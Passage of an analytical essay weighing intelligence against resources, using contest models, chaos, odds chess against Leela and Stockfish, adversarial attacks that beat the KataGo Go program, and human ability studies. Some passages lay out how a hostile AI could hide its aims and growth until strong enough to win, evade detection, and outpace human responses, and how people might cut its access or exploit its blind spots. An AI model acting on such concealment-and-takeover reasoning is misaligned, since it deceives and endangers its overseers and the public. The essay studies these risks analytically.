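| 2 | 0.1% | 10,000 times |

The break-even points at r = 1 and r = 2 match Lanchester's linear and square laws. Skill and resources are the same in every row of the table, so who would win depends partly on r.

In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) derived the version without a skill term from a few assumptions, including that the result between two parties doesn't depend on how hard a third party tries. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe another interpretation, in which r measures noise. When r is close to zero, extra resources barely change the odds, and when r is very large, the side that commits more almost always wins.

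We can't use the formula to test the overriding claim, because the claim is built into it. For any resource gap short of total, a large enough value of a brings p as close to 1 as you like. Whether a can get that large in a real conflict is the question of headroom again. If x is zero, however, p is zero whatever the skill. The result also depends on where a enters the formula. If skill multiplied resources before the exponent applied, as in (a·x)ʳ, the 50% in the table would fall to 24%.

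Jia and colleagues explain why r is difficult to measure. Researchers can seldom observe effort directly, and they have no good way to combine morale and logistics with troop numbers. Effort also changes with the score, so an analysis of basketball dropped games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, when coaches often rest their best players. Some rival formulas use the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of the ratio, and researchers have found the leading versions almost impossible to tell apart with data. Chess is unusually helpful because players have recorded how much material a given lead in skill can offset.

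### When to fight

These formulas treat resources as fixed, but a side that can grow may do better to wait. Suppose one side starts with a thousandth of its rival's resources, and the ratio between them doubles every year. After ten years it has doubled ten times, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the two sides are about level. If the smaller side also has tenfold skill and r = 1, its chance of winning a fight changes like this:

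| Year of the fight | Resources relative to rival | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.016 | 14% |
| 7 | 0.128 | 56% |
| 10 | 1.024 | 91% |

With the skill advantage, the fight becomes even a little before year seven instead of in year ten. Under this kind of growth, even huge starting gaps matter less than they seem to. A side that began with a millionth of its rival's resources would catch up in about twenty years instead of ten.

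The growing side therefore has a strong reason to avoid an early fight, and perhaps to hide its aims or its growth. Its rival has a reason to fight early, since it would almost certainly win in year 0 but probably lose in year 7. But the rival would have to recognise the danger while the growing side still looks harmless, which is hard, and justifying an early fight to anyone who doubts the forecast is harder. Waiting is risky for the growing side too, because its rival may discover the plan or a third party may grow faster.

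The assumption about growth needs at least as much scrutiny as the one about skill. The arithmetic doesn't show that intelligence alone could double a side's relative resources every year. Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about whether one small team could outgrow the rest of the world was largely about this question. A side may also need its rival's permission to buy what it needs to grow, such as chips or electricity. But people may supply these resources willingly if the AI system is making them money.

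### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

A more intelligent side might also win by seeing further ahead. In many systems there is a limit to how much this can help. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, discuss chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error δ grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every τ days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for:

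T = τ·ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast horizon by τ·ln(1,000), or about 6.9τ, where τ is the error-growth time. If τ is one day, this adds about a week, and a millionfold improvement adds about two weeks.

According to AI Impacts, uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks. No player, however intelligent, can measure the ball's position more finely than an atom's width, so none can predict its path much beyond that point. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of useful weather forecasts at about ten days, though they note that some statistical predictions, such as typical weather for the season, remain possible much further ahead.

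AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to people. Chaotic activity in neurons typically has an error-growth time of less than a second, so even a thousandfold better brain scan would extend an exact forecast of that activity by less than seven seconds. This rules out stories in which an AI says one odd sentence to its operator and sets off a long, precisely planned chain of events that ends in disaster. AI Impacts also suggests that people would be harder to manipulate than some writers assume. That conclusion seems weaker to me, because con artists and advertisers succeed by relying on habits that many people share, without predicting anyone's neurons.

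### Does intelligence count for less in complex games?

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel draws the much broader conclusion that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex. Play becomes chaotic and good data becomes scarce, so numbers, positions and resources count for more. Hoel says that even he, an unpractised chess player, would easily beat a player a hundred times smarter than any human if it had only a king and pawns against his full set of pieces. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, he thinks a 30-second head start would probably let great human players consistently beat a superintelligence. On this view, a lone AI trying to conquer the world would be like a StarCraft player with one worker against an opponent whose bases cover the map.

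Hoel is right that some positions are hopeless, which is enough to refute the claim that intelligence always overrides other advantages. His claim about complexity is less convincing, because chess is far more complex than noughts and crosses and intelligence matters far more in it. Intelligence probably helps most in games that are too complex to solve but still predictable enough to reward planning. The StarCraft figure is a guess, since Hoel reports no test of it.

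Noise doesn't favour the side with more resources either. In the contest success function, more noise means a lower r, which makes a large lead in resources less decisive. Noise therefore helps whichever side would otherwise lose, which in Hoel's scenario is the AI. But an AI that had to win a long series of separate fights would probably fail, because even with a 50% chance in each fight, it would have only about a one in a thousand chance of winning ten in a row.

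Hoel also imagines conquest beginning with a single agent that has almost nothing and must fight everyone. One of his readers replied that people might instead gradually hand over their decisions. Another pointed out that his claim that no strategy can consistently conquer the world depends heavily on the word "consistently". A strategy that usually failed could still justify precautions.

### Steering what cannot be predicted

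*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the case from chaos against superintelligence would also imply that humans can't plan. People manage by finding the regular parts of the world, and nobody has shown that they have found nearly all of them. The essay adds that an agent can sometimes make a chaotic system predictable instead of forecasting its chaotic behavior. For example, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

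Frequent correction greatly reduces the precision an agent needs. To forecast a chaotic system 100 error-growth times ahead, the agent must start with an error about 10⁴³ times smaller than the one it can tolerate. If it can observe and correct the system after every error-growth time, the error grows only 2.7-fold between corrections. Agents can also reduce their need for precise forecasts. A pinball player can aim for the less chaotic parts of the table, and a traveler can pack for any weather.

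Steering a chaotic system requires continual adjustment. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust what they do every day. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* says that chaotic systems in general stop doing what you wanted once you lose contact with them. An agent also needs enough force to make the corrections, and an opponent may be pushing the other way. An AI with continuous access to computers, money and people could keep adjusting its plans, unlike an AI with one chance to send a message. Cutting off that access would therefore limit it more than making the world harder to forecast would.

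## Board games: handicaps and exploitable champions

Chess players have measured how much material a lead in skill can make up for, which military theorists could only estimate. When a strong player meets a much weaker one, they often play an odds game, in which the stronger player starts without a piece such as the queen. Both sides see the whole board and follow the same rules, and their earlier results give a separate measure of skill, so odds games test the overriding claim about as cleanly as any contest can. The board game Go provides a different kind of evidence, because programs that play it far better than any person have lost to opponents that amateurs can beat.

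### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the formula predicts A's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of ½. A 400-point lead gives 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or 0.91, which is ten-to-one odds. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. In the contest success function, a side with ten times the skill and equal resources also has ten-to-one odds. A player's rating rises after scoring better than the formula predicted and falls after scoring worse.

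In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal uses the Elo formula to estimate his chance of beating the chess program Stockfish 14. He estimates his own rating at about 1,100, while Stockfish has an estimated 3,549. For comparison, a chess master has about 2,200, and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, had 2,853. The 2,449-point gap between titotal and Stockfish, divided by 400, is about 6.12, and 10^6.12 is about 1.3 million, so he should expect to win about one game in 1.3 million. The formula is less accurate for very large gaps, and titotal thinks his real chance is even lower, since he would probably need to stumble on a bug in the program.

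An Elo rating measures a player's average strength against the usual range of opponents, from the normal starting position. Because Elo ranks all players on a single scale, it implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more reliably. This prediction works well for most chess players but fails badly for some Go programs.

### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal then played Stockfish at full strength with some of its pieces removed. With odds of a queen, he won nine games out of ten. With odds of two bishops, he won two out of four. With odds of a rook, he lost about 20 games before he managed a draw and needed about 30 more to get a win, which is a win rate of about 2%. With odds of a knight, he lost every time.

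He tried to avoid gross blunders and traded pieces whenever he could. On the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. At queen odds, titotal started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, the count would be 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

The rook helped him much less than its nominal value suggests, because a resource advantage is worth little to someone who loses before they can use it. A rook starts in the corner and usually matters most late in the game, so titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms during the opening. By the time his extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

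If a two-bishop handicap gives titotal an even score, it offsets the whole gap of 2,449 points. Four games are weak evidence for that, since two wins would be consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The result at queen odds is stronger evidence that the handicap matters, because a player with a one-in-a-million chance on equal terms would not win nine games out of ten by luck.

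titotal aimed his conclusion at an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details hardly matter because the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal's answer is that he can beat a grandmaster, and even Stockfish, if he has an extra queen. He argues that for any level of intelligence there is some disadvantage in resources too large to overcome. He adds that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might therefore defeat a much more intelligent rogue one.

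The general point is right, as Hoel's hopeless positions already showed. But it doesn't establish where the limit lies, and titotal's figures are a poor guide even for chess.

A handicap's value depends on who receives it. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, is rated about 2,400 and has played many games against his students at knight odds. He would expect to break even with a student rated about 1,800, so the knight is worth about 600 points at that level. It is worth only 400 when an 1,800 player gives it to a 1,400 player. Kaufman puts its value at about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster), and at perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose a piece by accident anyway. titotal's father used to beat him at queen odds when he was a child. People need some skill before extra resources help them much,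 and the contest success function leaves this out by treating skill and resources as separate terms.

### Playing against a perfect opponent who isn't there

The more serious objection to titotal's experiment is that Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the strongest possible reply. This is sensible when the two sides start level, but at queen odds every move loses to perfect play, so Stockfish picks the move that loses most slowly. It rates a trap that would fool most amateurs as a bad move if a perfect opponent could see through it. titotal suspected this problem, and noted that a human grandmaster might do better than a program by choosing positions that titotal would find difficult.

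Programmers have since tested this on Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes Leela evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put its strength when playing without its queen at about 1,800 on Lichess, a free chess website whose ratings run higher than official ones at that level. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the project used only contempt for its first year, and then volunteers trained much stronger networks for particular handicaps.

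*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the programmers trained Leela for knight odds. They had it play many games without a knight against a program that imitated strong human players, and used those games to adjust its network. The new version then played 18 unofficial games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. It won 14, drew two and lost two. The best earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten in its three matches at knight odds against grandmasters.

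The next improvement came from changing how Leela searches. A chess program of this kind builds a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the moves that look best, ordinarily for both sides. The longer it searches, the better the opponent's replies in its calculations, and the more often it rejects a trap that a real opponent would fall into.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, keeps the imagined opponent fallible. After the program has examined one of the opponent's positions a set number of times, it freezes the share of attention that each reply has received. A reply that looked plausible at first keeps its share even if deeper search shows that it is a blunder. The program goes on searching its own moves as deeply as it likes. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

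| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, 25 times as much calculation made the program play worse, because the search assumed an unrealistic opponent. With a more realistic model of the opponent, the same extra calculation raised the win rate from 58% to 82%. Joshi also reports a gain of about 150 Elo points against people online.

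Part of the bots' advantage seems to come from ordinary good play in a bad position rather than trickery. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that a player who is behind should avoid even trades against any opponent, since being down nine to eight is better than being down five to four. In his tests, the odds bots did far better than normal programs against opponents trained on human games. He says they also did better against traditional chess programs, though probably by less. Kaufman helps run the bots, so he is not a neutral judge, but the games are public and many of the opponents are well known.

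### Results against masters and grandmasters

The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Leela beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the second-ranked player in the world, 14 to 2 in blitz games at knight odds. Blitz games usually give each player about three to eight minutes. Nakamura then tried rook odds, with three minutes each plus two seconds per move. According to Kaufman, he expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, but he lost 9½ to 4½. He had drawn a match of even faster games at queen odds.

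Other elite players did no better with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the bot's blitz results from February 2025 onwards at rook odds against identified grandmasters in the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2,714. The bot won 39 games, drew 11 and lost nine.

The event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a stricter test. Nineteen strong players met at a chess club and played Leela at classical time limits, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Wins and draws earned prize money, and playing in a shared room ruled out cheating. Leela ran on one person's home computers, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Of the 38 games, 31 were at rook odds, and Leela won 18 of those, drew eight and lost five.

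The Elo formula can be used in reverse to estimate a rating lead from a score. Leela scored 22 points out of 31, counting draws as half, and its opponents scored nine. That score implies a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(22/9), or about 155 points. The opponents' average rating was 2,166, so Leela performed like a player rated 2,321 who had started with a full set of pieces. The true figure is probably a little higher, because 12 of the 17 players who took rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and the ratings of improving young players tend to lag behind their strength.

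Players had to play extremely well to beat Leela. Lichess calculates an accuracy score by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's, and nobody in Jerusalem won with less than 97%. Some players lost with 90 to 92%. Leela usually won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something, rather than through one obvious blunder. The two sides were then close to level, and the opponent's small errors decided the game.

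From these games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2,400 (international master level) to break even at rook odds under classical time limits, and about 2,600 (strong grandmaster level) at knight odds. At queen odds, it estimates that a person needs to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz. titotal, rated more than a thousand points below that, won nine games in ten against Stockfish with the same handicap. Some of the difference comes from the faster pace of blitz, but most of it surely comes from the opponent. An estimate of how large a material handicap skill can overcome is only as good as the play of the side with fewer pieces, and for years even the best programs played that side badly.

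Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest at an intermediate handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games within 16 hours. At three minutes a game, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman then added an extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the new limit. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating over 2,700, won the prize, scoring 20 points to Leela's 14. Felix Xie came next with 25 to Leela's 32, and nobody else came close to an even score.

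Xiong had a losing record on his first day. He said that having played many very fast games against the full queen-odds bot had helped. Opponents could draw fairly easily by repeating moves while they were still well ahead, although draws wouldn't win the prize. A weaker side that needs only to avoid defeat may therefore have an easier task than one that needs to win.

### Thinking time, and who chooses to play

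Time limits affect these results so much that a handicap has no single value. Leela's blitz results at rook odds against top grandmasters correspond to a rating of 2,909, compared with 2,321 in Jerusalem. The gap is about 600 points, slightly more than the usual estimate of 500 for how much better people play in classical games than in blitz. Even one second per move mattered in the queen-for-knight challenge, because beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average and players ran short of time at the end.

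In the forum discussion *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves nothing because people make silly errors at that speed. Kaufman replied that a bot's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits, and that strong players are hard to recruit for long games. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman had estimated that knight odds would be about fair for Nakamura with ten minutes each plus five seconds per move. Nakamura had just lost 14 to 2 with less time. In January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led a classical match at knight odds 4–3 with one game left, so he could not lose the match, according to a message from Kaufman that Blass (2025) reproduces in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

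Whittington's objection is fair for the blitz scores, but it doesn't explain the results in Jerusalem, where the players had 90 minutes each and still lost most of their games with an extra rook. The lesson about time seems to me at least as important as the one about material. People who can slow a contest down and check each decision before making it get much more out of the same resources.

The bots had played over a million games by December 2025, nearly 700,000 of them at queen odds, but most of those games are less reliable evidence than the matches. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts games by handicap, time limit and the player's rating, and reports that its author won a little more often than the data predicted. He suspects that people who keep losing stay and try again, but get bored or move to a harder handicap once they start winning regularly, so their records contain more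 losses than their final skill would produce. Players may also copy Leela's fast pace, and one reader added that people probably resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available.

Estimates of break-even ratings from this data have further problems. The data included too few highly rated players at the smaller handicaps, so the author had to extrapolate, and he guesses that all his estimates are too high by a couple of hundred points. In one category, a single user who played more than a thousand games caused a visible spike. All these biases make Leela look stronger than it is, so the prize events, where known players had a reason to try, deserve more weight.

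The same discussion includes a reader who had played about 15 normal games of chess in their life and played Leela when it had no bishops or knights. They lost several games, drew one by stalemate and then won, after about 40 minutes in total. They knew from books and videos that they should defend their pieces and trade when ahead. Leela's skill could make up for a missing rook against a master but not, in the end, for four missing pieces against a near-beginner with a little good advice.

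### A Go champion that loses to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, is far better than any human professional.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, which they called the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to that network and see the output, but not the network's internal workings. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

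The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead on points, which ended the game. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule, then trained a second adversary with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

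This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's win rate rose with more search, but far too slowly for this to be a practical defence.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats everyone else, including those amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle. KataGo is superhuman on average but very weak in the worst case, when an opponent has found its blind spot. Enthusiasts and professionals had not discovered the problem in years of play.

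People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. In that game the bot had more resources and was far better at ordinary Go, but Pelrine won because he knew this one weakness.

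Finding the flaw took a great deal of skill and computing power before the game started, and the adversary only carried out the result, so this was not simply a victory for the less intelligent side. The researchers could also practise as often as they liked against an exact copy of their opponent that never learned from its defeats, an advantage people may not have in a real conflict. People who control an AI system's code could do something similar in advance, but an AI system that had escaped and was still learning would be a harder target.

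An AI system might also look for blind spots in people. The Go method would not transfer directly, because the system could not play the same person millions of times. Leela's programmers partly got around this by training it against programs that imitate human players, from which it learned the mistakes people generally make.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary could hardly win a game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions. It used a slightly different form of the same attack to win 47% of its games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

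Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, made a more thorough attempt and tested three defences. The first was the developers' own training on ring positions, which by then had gone on for much longer. The second was a staged arms race, in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained an attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. For the third they built a new Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's design. They then trained new attackers against each one. The table gives the attackers' win rates when the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move:

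| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| New program with a different network | 78% |

All three attacks were again versions of the ring. People find them similar and about equally easy to stop, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. Another attacker found a new way to make KataGo lose a large area, by getting it to give up two stones for nothing. This attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 positions per move, after using only 6% as much computing power as KataGo.

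The defences did make attacks less reliable and increase the computing power they required. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had already faced. One new attacker beat that version 81% of the time at 512 positions per move but only 4% of the time at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any single known attack took little computing power, while finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. They suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

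They think self-play itself is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits a mistake they all share. Joshi suggests search-contempt could help, because it steers training games towards positions the network misjudges.

Other researchers have looked for similar weaknesses elsewhere. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for situations an AI player handles badly without training an attacker. Finding weaknesses with less effort would help with the most demanding part of the repair, but it would also help attackers. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied programs that had learned small poker games and other games by self-play, and let an attacker remove some of their moves. In one family of poker games, a well-chosen removal did 2.2 times as much damage as a random one in the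 smallest version and 4.8 times as much in the largest, and further training did not let the programs recover. A Go player cannot forbid an opponent's moves, so this result is more about dependence on a few key options than about blind spots. It also suggests that cutting off an AI system's access would limit it most if people knew which kinds of access it relied on.

Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be an easy place to make a program reliable. The rules are fixed, the attacker has few possible moves, and the program is already far better than people. The program still has this blind spot, which suggests that extra skill alone isn't enough to remove blind spots. A superintelligence might therefore have serious weaknesses too, but people would have to find one before the conflict was decided. The superintelligence might also find and repair its own flaws, which KataGo cannot do.

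### How a real conflict differs

titotal thinks most of the differences between chess and the world favour the more intelligent side. The world has secrets, many more possible strategies, new technology, and allies who can change sides. A chess player can't invent a new piece or persuade the opponent's bishop to defect. On the other hand, the gap in resources could be far wider than a missing queen. An AI system that people discovered early might face all the world's armed forces while it still depended on people for electricity and computers. As titotal puts it, outthinking a missile that is heading for your server farm is "somewhat hard".

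His example depends on people discovering the system early. Both players in an odds game know from the first move that they are opponents. One of titotal's readers replied that a malevolent AI would not announce itself while it was weak, and that detecting deceit is also a contest of intelligence. If the AI can choose when the conflict begins, it can wait until the handicap is smaller, as the growing side does in the models of when to fight. Chess players also take turns, so a faster thinker gets no extra moves. Outside chess, a system that thinks and acts much faster than people could act many times before they responded.

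Practice also matters. Xiong beat Leela after losing to it, and titotal needed about 50 games to win one at rook odds. Both could lose without harm and play again, but people facing a hostile superintelligence might not get a second chance. An AI system that revealed itself by failing in its first attempt might not get one either.

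## People: cognitive ability in strategic games, combat tasks and careers

Scores on standard mental tests predict to some degree how well a person will do at many unrelated tasks, whereas a chess rating measures skill at a single game. Researchers can therefore test people, then see who wins a game that none of them has practised, who fights better, and who ends up with money and power.

### Guessing what other people will guess

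Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a Raven test, a set of 60 puzzles in which the student picks the piece that completes a visual pattern. They classed students who scored in the top half of their session as high ability and the rest as low ability. The students then formed groups of three, and each group played a game ten times. In every round, each player chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70% of the group's average won $6.

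If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so 35 looks like a good guess. A player who expects everyone to work this out should go lower, and the only Nash equilibrium is for all three to choose 0. But choosing 0 can easily lose when other people choose higher numbers, so players do best by reasoning only a little further than their opponents. For example, if the choices are 0, 20 and 50, the target is about 16, and the player who chose 20 wins.

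In groups that mixed high-ability and low-ability students, the high-ability students earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds, compared with average earnings of $20. The typical high-ability student took about 36% of the group's prize money, and the typical low-ability student took about 30%.

The high-ability students' advantage grew from 11 cents in the first round, which could easily have been chance, to 79 cents in the last. They seem to have learned faster rather than started with a better understanding of the game. Gill and Prowse estimated how many steps ahead each player was thinking, and found that high-ability players reasoned further when their opponents were also high-ability, while low-ability players did not adjust in this way. In groups of only high-ability students, all three players chose 0 in 29% of the last two rounds, compared with 13% in groups of only low-ability students.

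The advantage is small on the Elo scale. Under the contest success function with r = 1, the earnings over all ten rounds imply that high-ability players had about 1.2 times the skill of low-ability players, a lead of roughly 35 Elo points. In the last round the lead was about 80 points. By comparison, a knight is worth several hundred points to a decent chess player. The conversion is rough, and the comparison is between the two halves of a student population rather than its extremes.

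Among 270 students who filled in personality questionnaires, the more agreeable and emotionally stable players also did better, but the effect of test scores was about 75% larger.

### Cooperation in groups sorted by test score

Only one player could win each round of the guessing game, barring ties. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) studied games in which both players can gain, in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2019. They tested University of Warwick students with Raven puzzles and invited them back two days later, with separate sessions for high and low scorers. The researchers didn't tell the students how the groups were chosen, and hardly any of the students guessed.

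The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 4 × 48 = 192 units each. A player who defects in the first round, against a partner who then never cooperates again, can expect 50 + (3 × 25) = 125, because defecting gains 2 units in that round but loses an expected 69 over the later rounds.

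Both sets of students cooperated about equally often at first. As they played more matches, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring sessions but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. Much of the difference came from low-scoring players who defected right after a round in which both had cooperated, which usually ended the cooperation. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule correctly but don't apply it when they need to.

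Two further results support that explanation. In two other games, where breaking an established arrangement brings no immediate gain, sessions of high scorers and sessions of low scorers did about equally well. When the chance of another round fell to 50%, cooperation was low in nearly all sessions, so the high scorers did not cooperate simply because they were nicer people.

A player's earnings depended heavily on their partners. Proto and colleagues estimate that being in a low-scoring session instead of a mixed one reduced a player's earnings by about 3 units a round, whatever the player's own score. In the mixed sessions, high scorers earned somewhat more than the others, but the gap had nearly disappeared by the end, and the high scorers did not appear to be exploiting the others.

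This gives some hope that a more intelligent party would find it worthwhile to cooperate with people, but the players in those sessions did not know each other's scores. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues revealed the scores in a follow-up, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because high scorers trusted low-scoring partners less. In one version of a coordination game, where players must agree on one of two outcomes but prefer different ones, high scorers also tried to force their own favourite. An AI system and the people it dealt with would presumably know which of them was more intelligent.

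### Test scores, training and experience in combat tasks

Armies have to decide whether to spend money on recruiting or on training, so they have reason to measure how much a clever recruit is worth. American recruits take the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), and the Army groups the scores into a few broad categories.

Scribner, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Are Smart Tankers Better?*, found that Army tank crews did better in gunnery when their gunner and commander had higher scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT). Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, studied simulated air battles fought by operators of the Patriot, a missile system that shoots down aircraft. Operators with higher scores destroyed more enemy aircraft, lost less of what they were defending and wasted fewer missiles. Moving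 up one AFQT category helped at least as much as an extra year of experience or frequent training. Experience had the most consistent effect on performance after the test score.

Experience can also be worth far more than that in other jobs. RAND's *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel*, a review from 2005, describes research by Hammon and Horowitz on American pilots who fought practice battles against specialists in Soviet tactics. The table shows how the predicted results changed with the hours a pilot had flown over a whole career:

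| Career flying hours | Chance of shooting down the opponent | Chance of being shot down |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 42% | 8% |
| 4,000 | 49% | 3% |

A novice shoots down 2.5 opponents for every loss (35/14), and a veteran about 16 (49/3). If we take these ratios at face value, Lanchester's linear law implies that novices could break even against a force 2.5 times their size, and veterans against one about 16 times their size. The true effect of experience is probably smaller, because the best pilots may stay in the service longest and so have the most hours, as RAND points out about the same pilots' carrier landings.

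In the same research, F/A-18 pilots with more recent practice also bombed more accurately. Those who had not flown in the previous week missed their targets by an average of 100 feet, while those who had flown 20 hours missed by 35 feet.

If intelligence is skill at finding actions that achieve goals, training can increase it, and a veteran pilot is more intelligent at air combat than a novice with the same test score. The pilots' results therefore support the equal-resources claim, because the more skilled pilots won more often with much the same aircraft and opponents. The results also show that a general mental test can be a poor measure of skill at a particular kind of conflict. An AI system might be brilliant at most cognitive tasks and still lack practice at fighting, although it could perhaps get that practice in simulations much faster than a person can.

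Winkler, Fernandez and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators*, found that groups with higher average test scores were better at providing battlefield communications.

This evidence is limited because it comes from firing ranges and simulators, where crews are not under enemy fire, and most of it is over thirty years old. RAND already called the literature somewhat outdated in 2005. Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek write in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality* that fifty years of research on military recruitment have revealed little about which personal attributes make people perform well in uniform.

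### Politicians, chief executives and top earners

Rising to command an army takes more than operating a missile system well. The best evidence on who reaches top positions comes from Swedish records. Sweden required most young men to take a cognitive test at about 18, before military service, and researchers can link the scores to the men's later careers. The data provide much less evidence about women.

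Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) found in *Who Becomes a Politician?* that local councillors and members of parliament had scored significantly higher than the people they represent, both on the cognitive test and on a psychologist's rating of leadership. The researchers still found these differences after accounting for family background, so the tendency of clever people to come from well-connected families does not fully explain them.

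Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied more than a million men in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018). The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, about level with doctors. At that level, about 170,000 men in a million would score higher. Chief executives stood out more on a measure that combined cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of personality, which put the median one in the top 5%.

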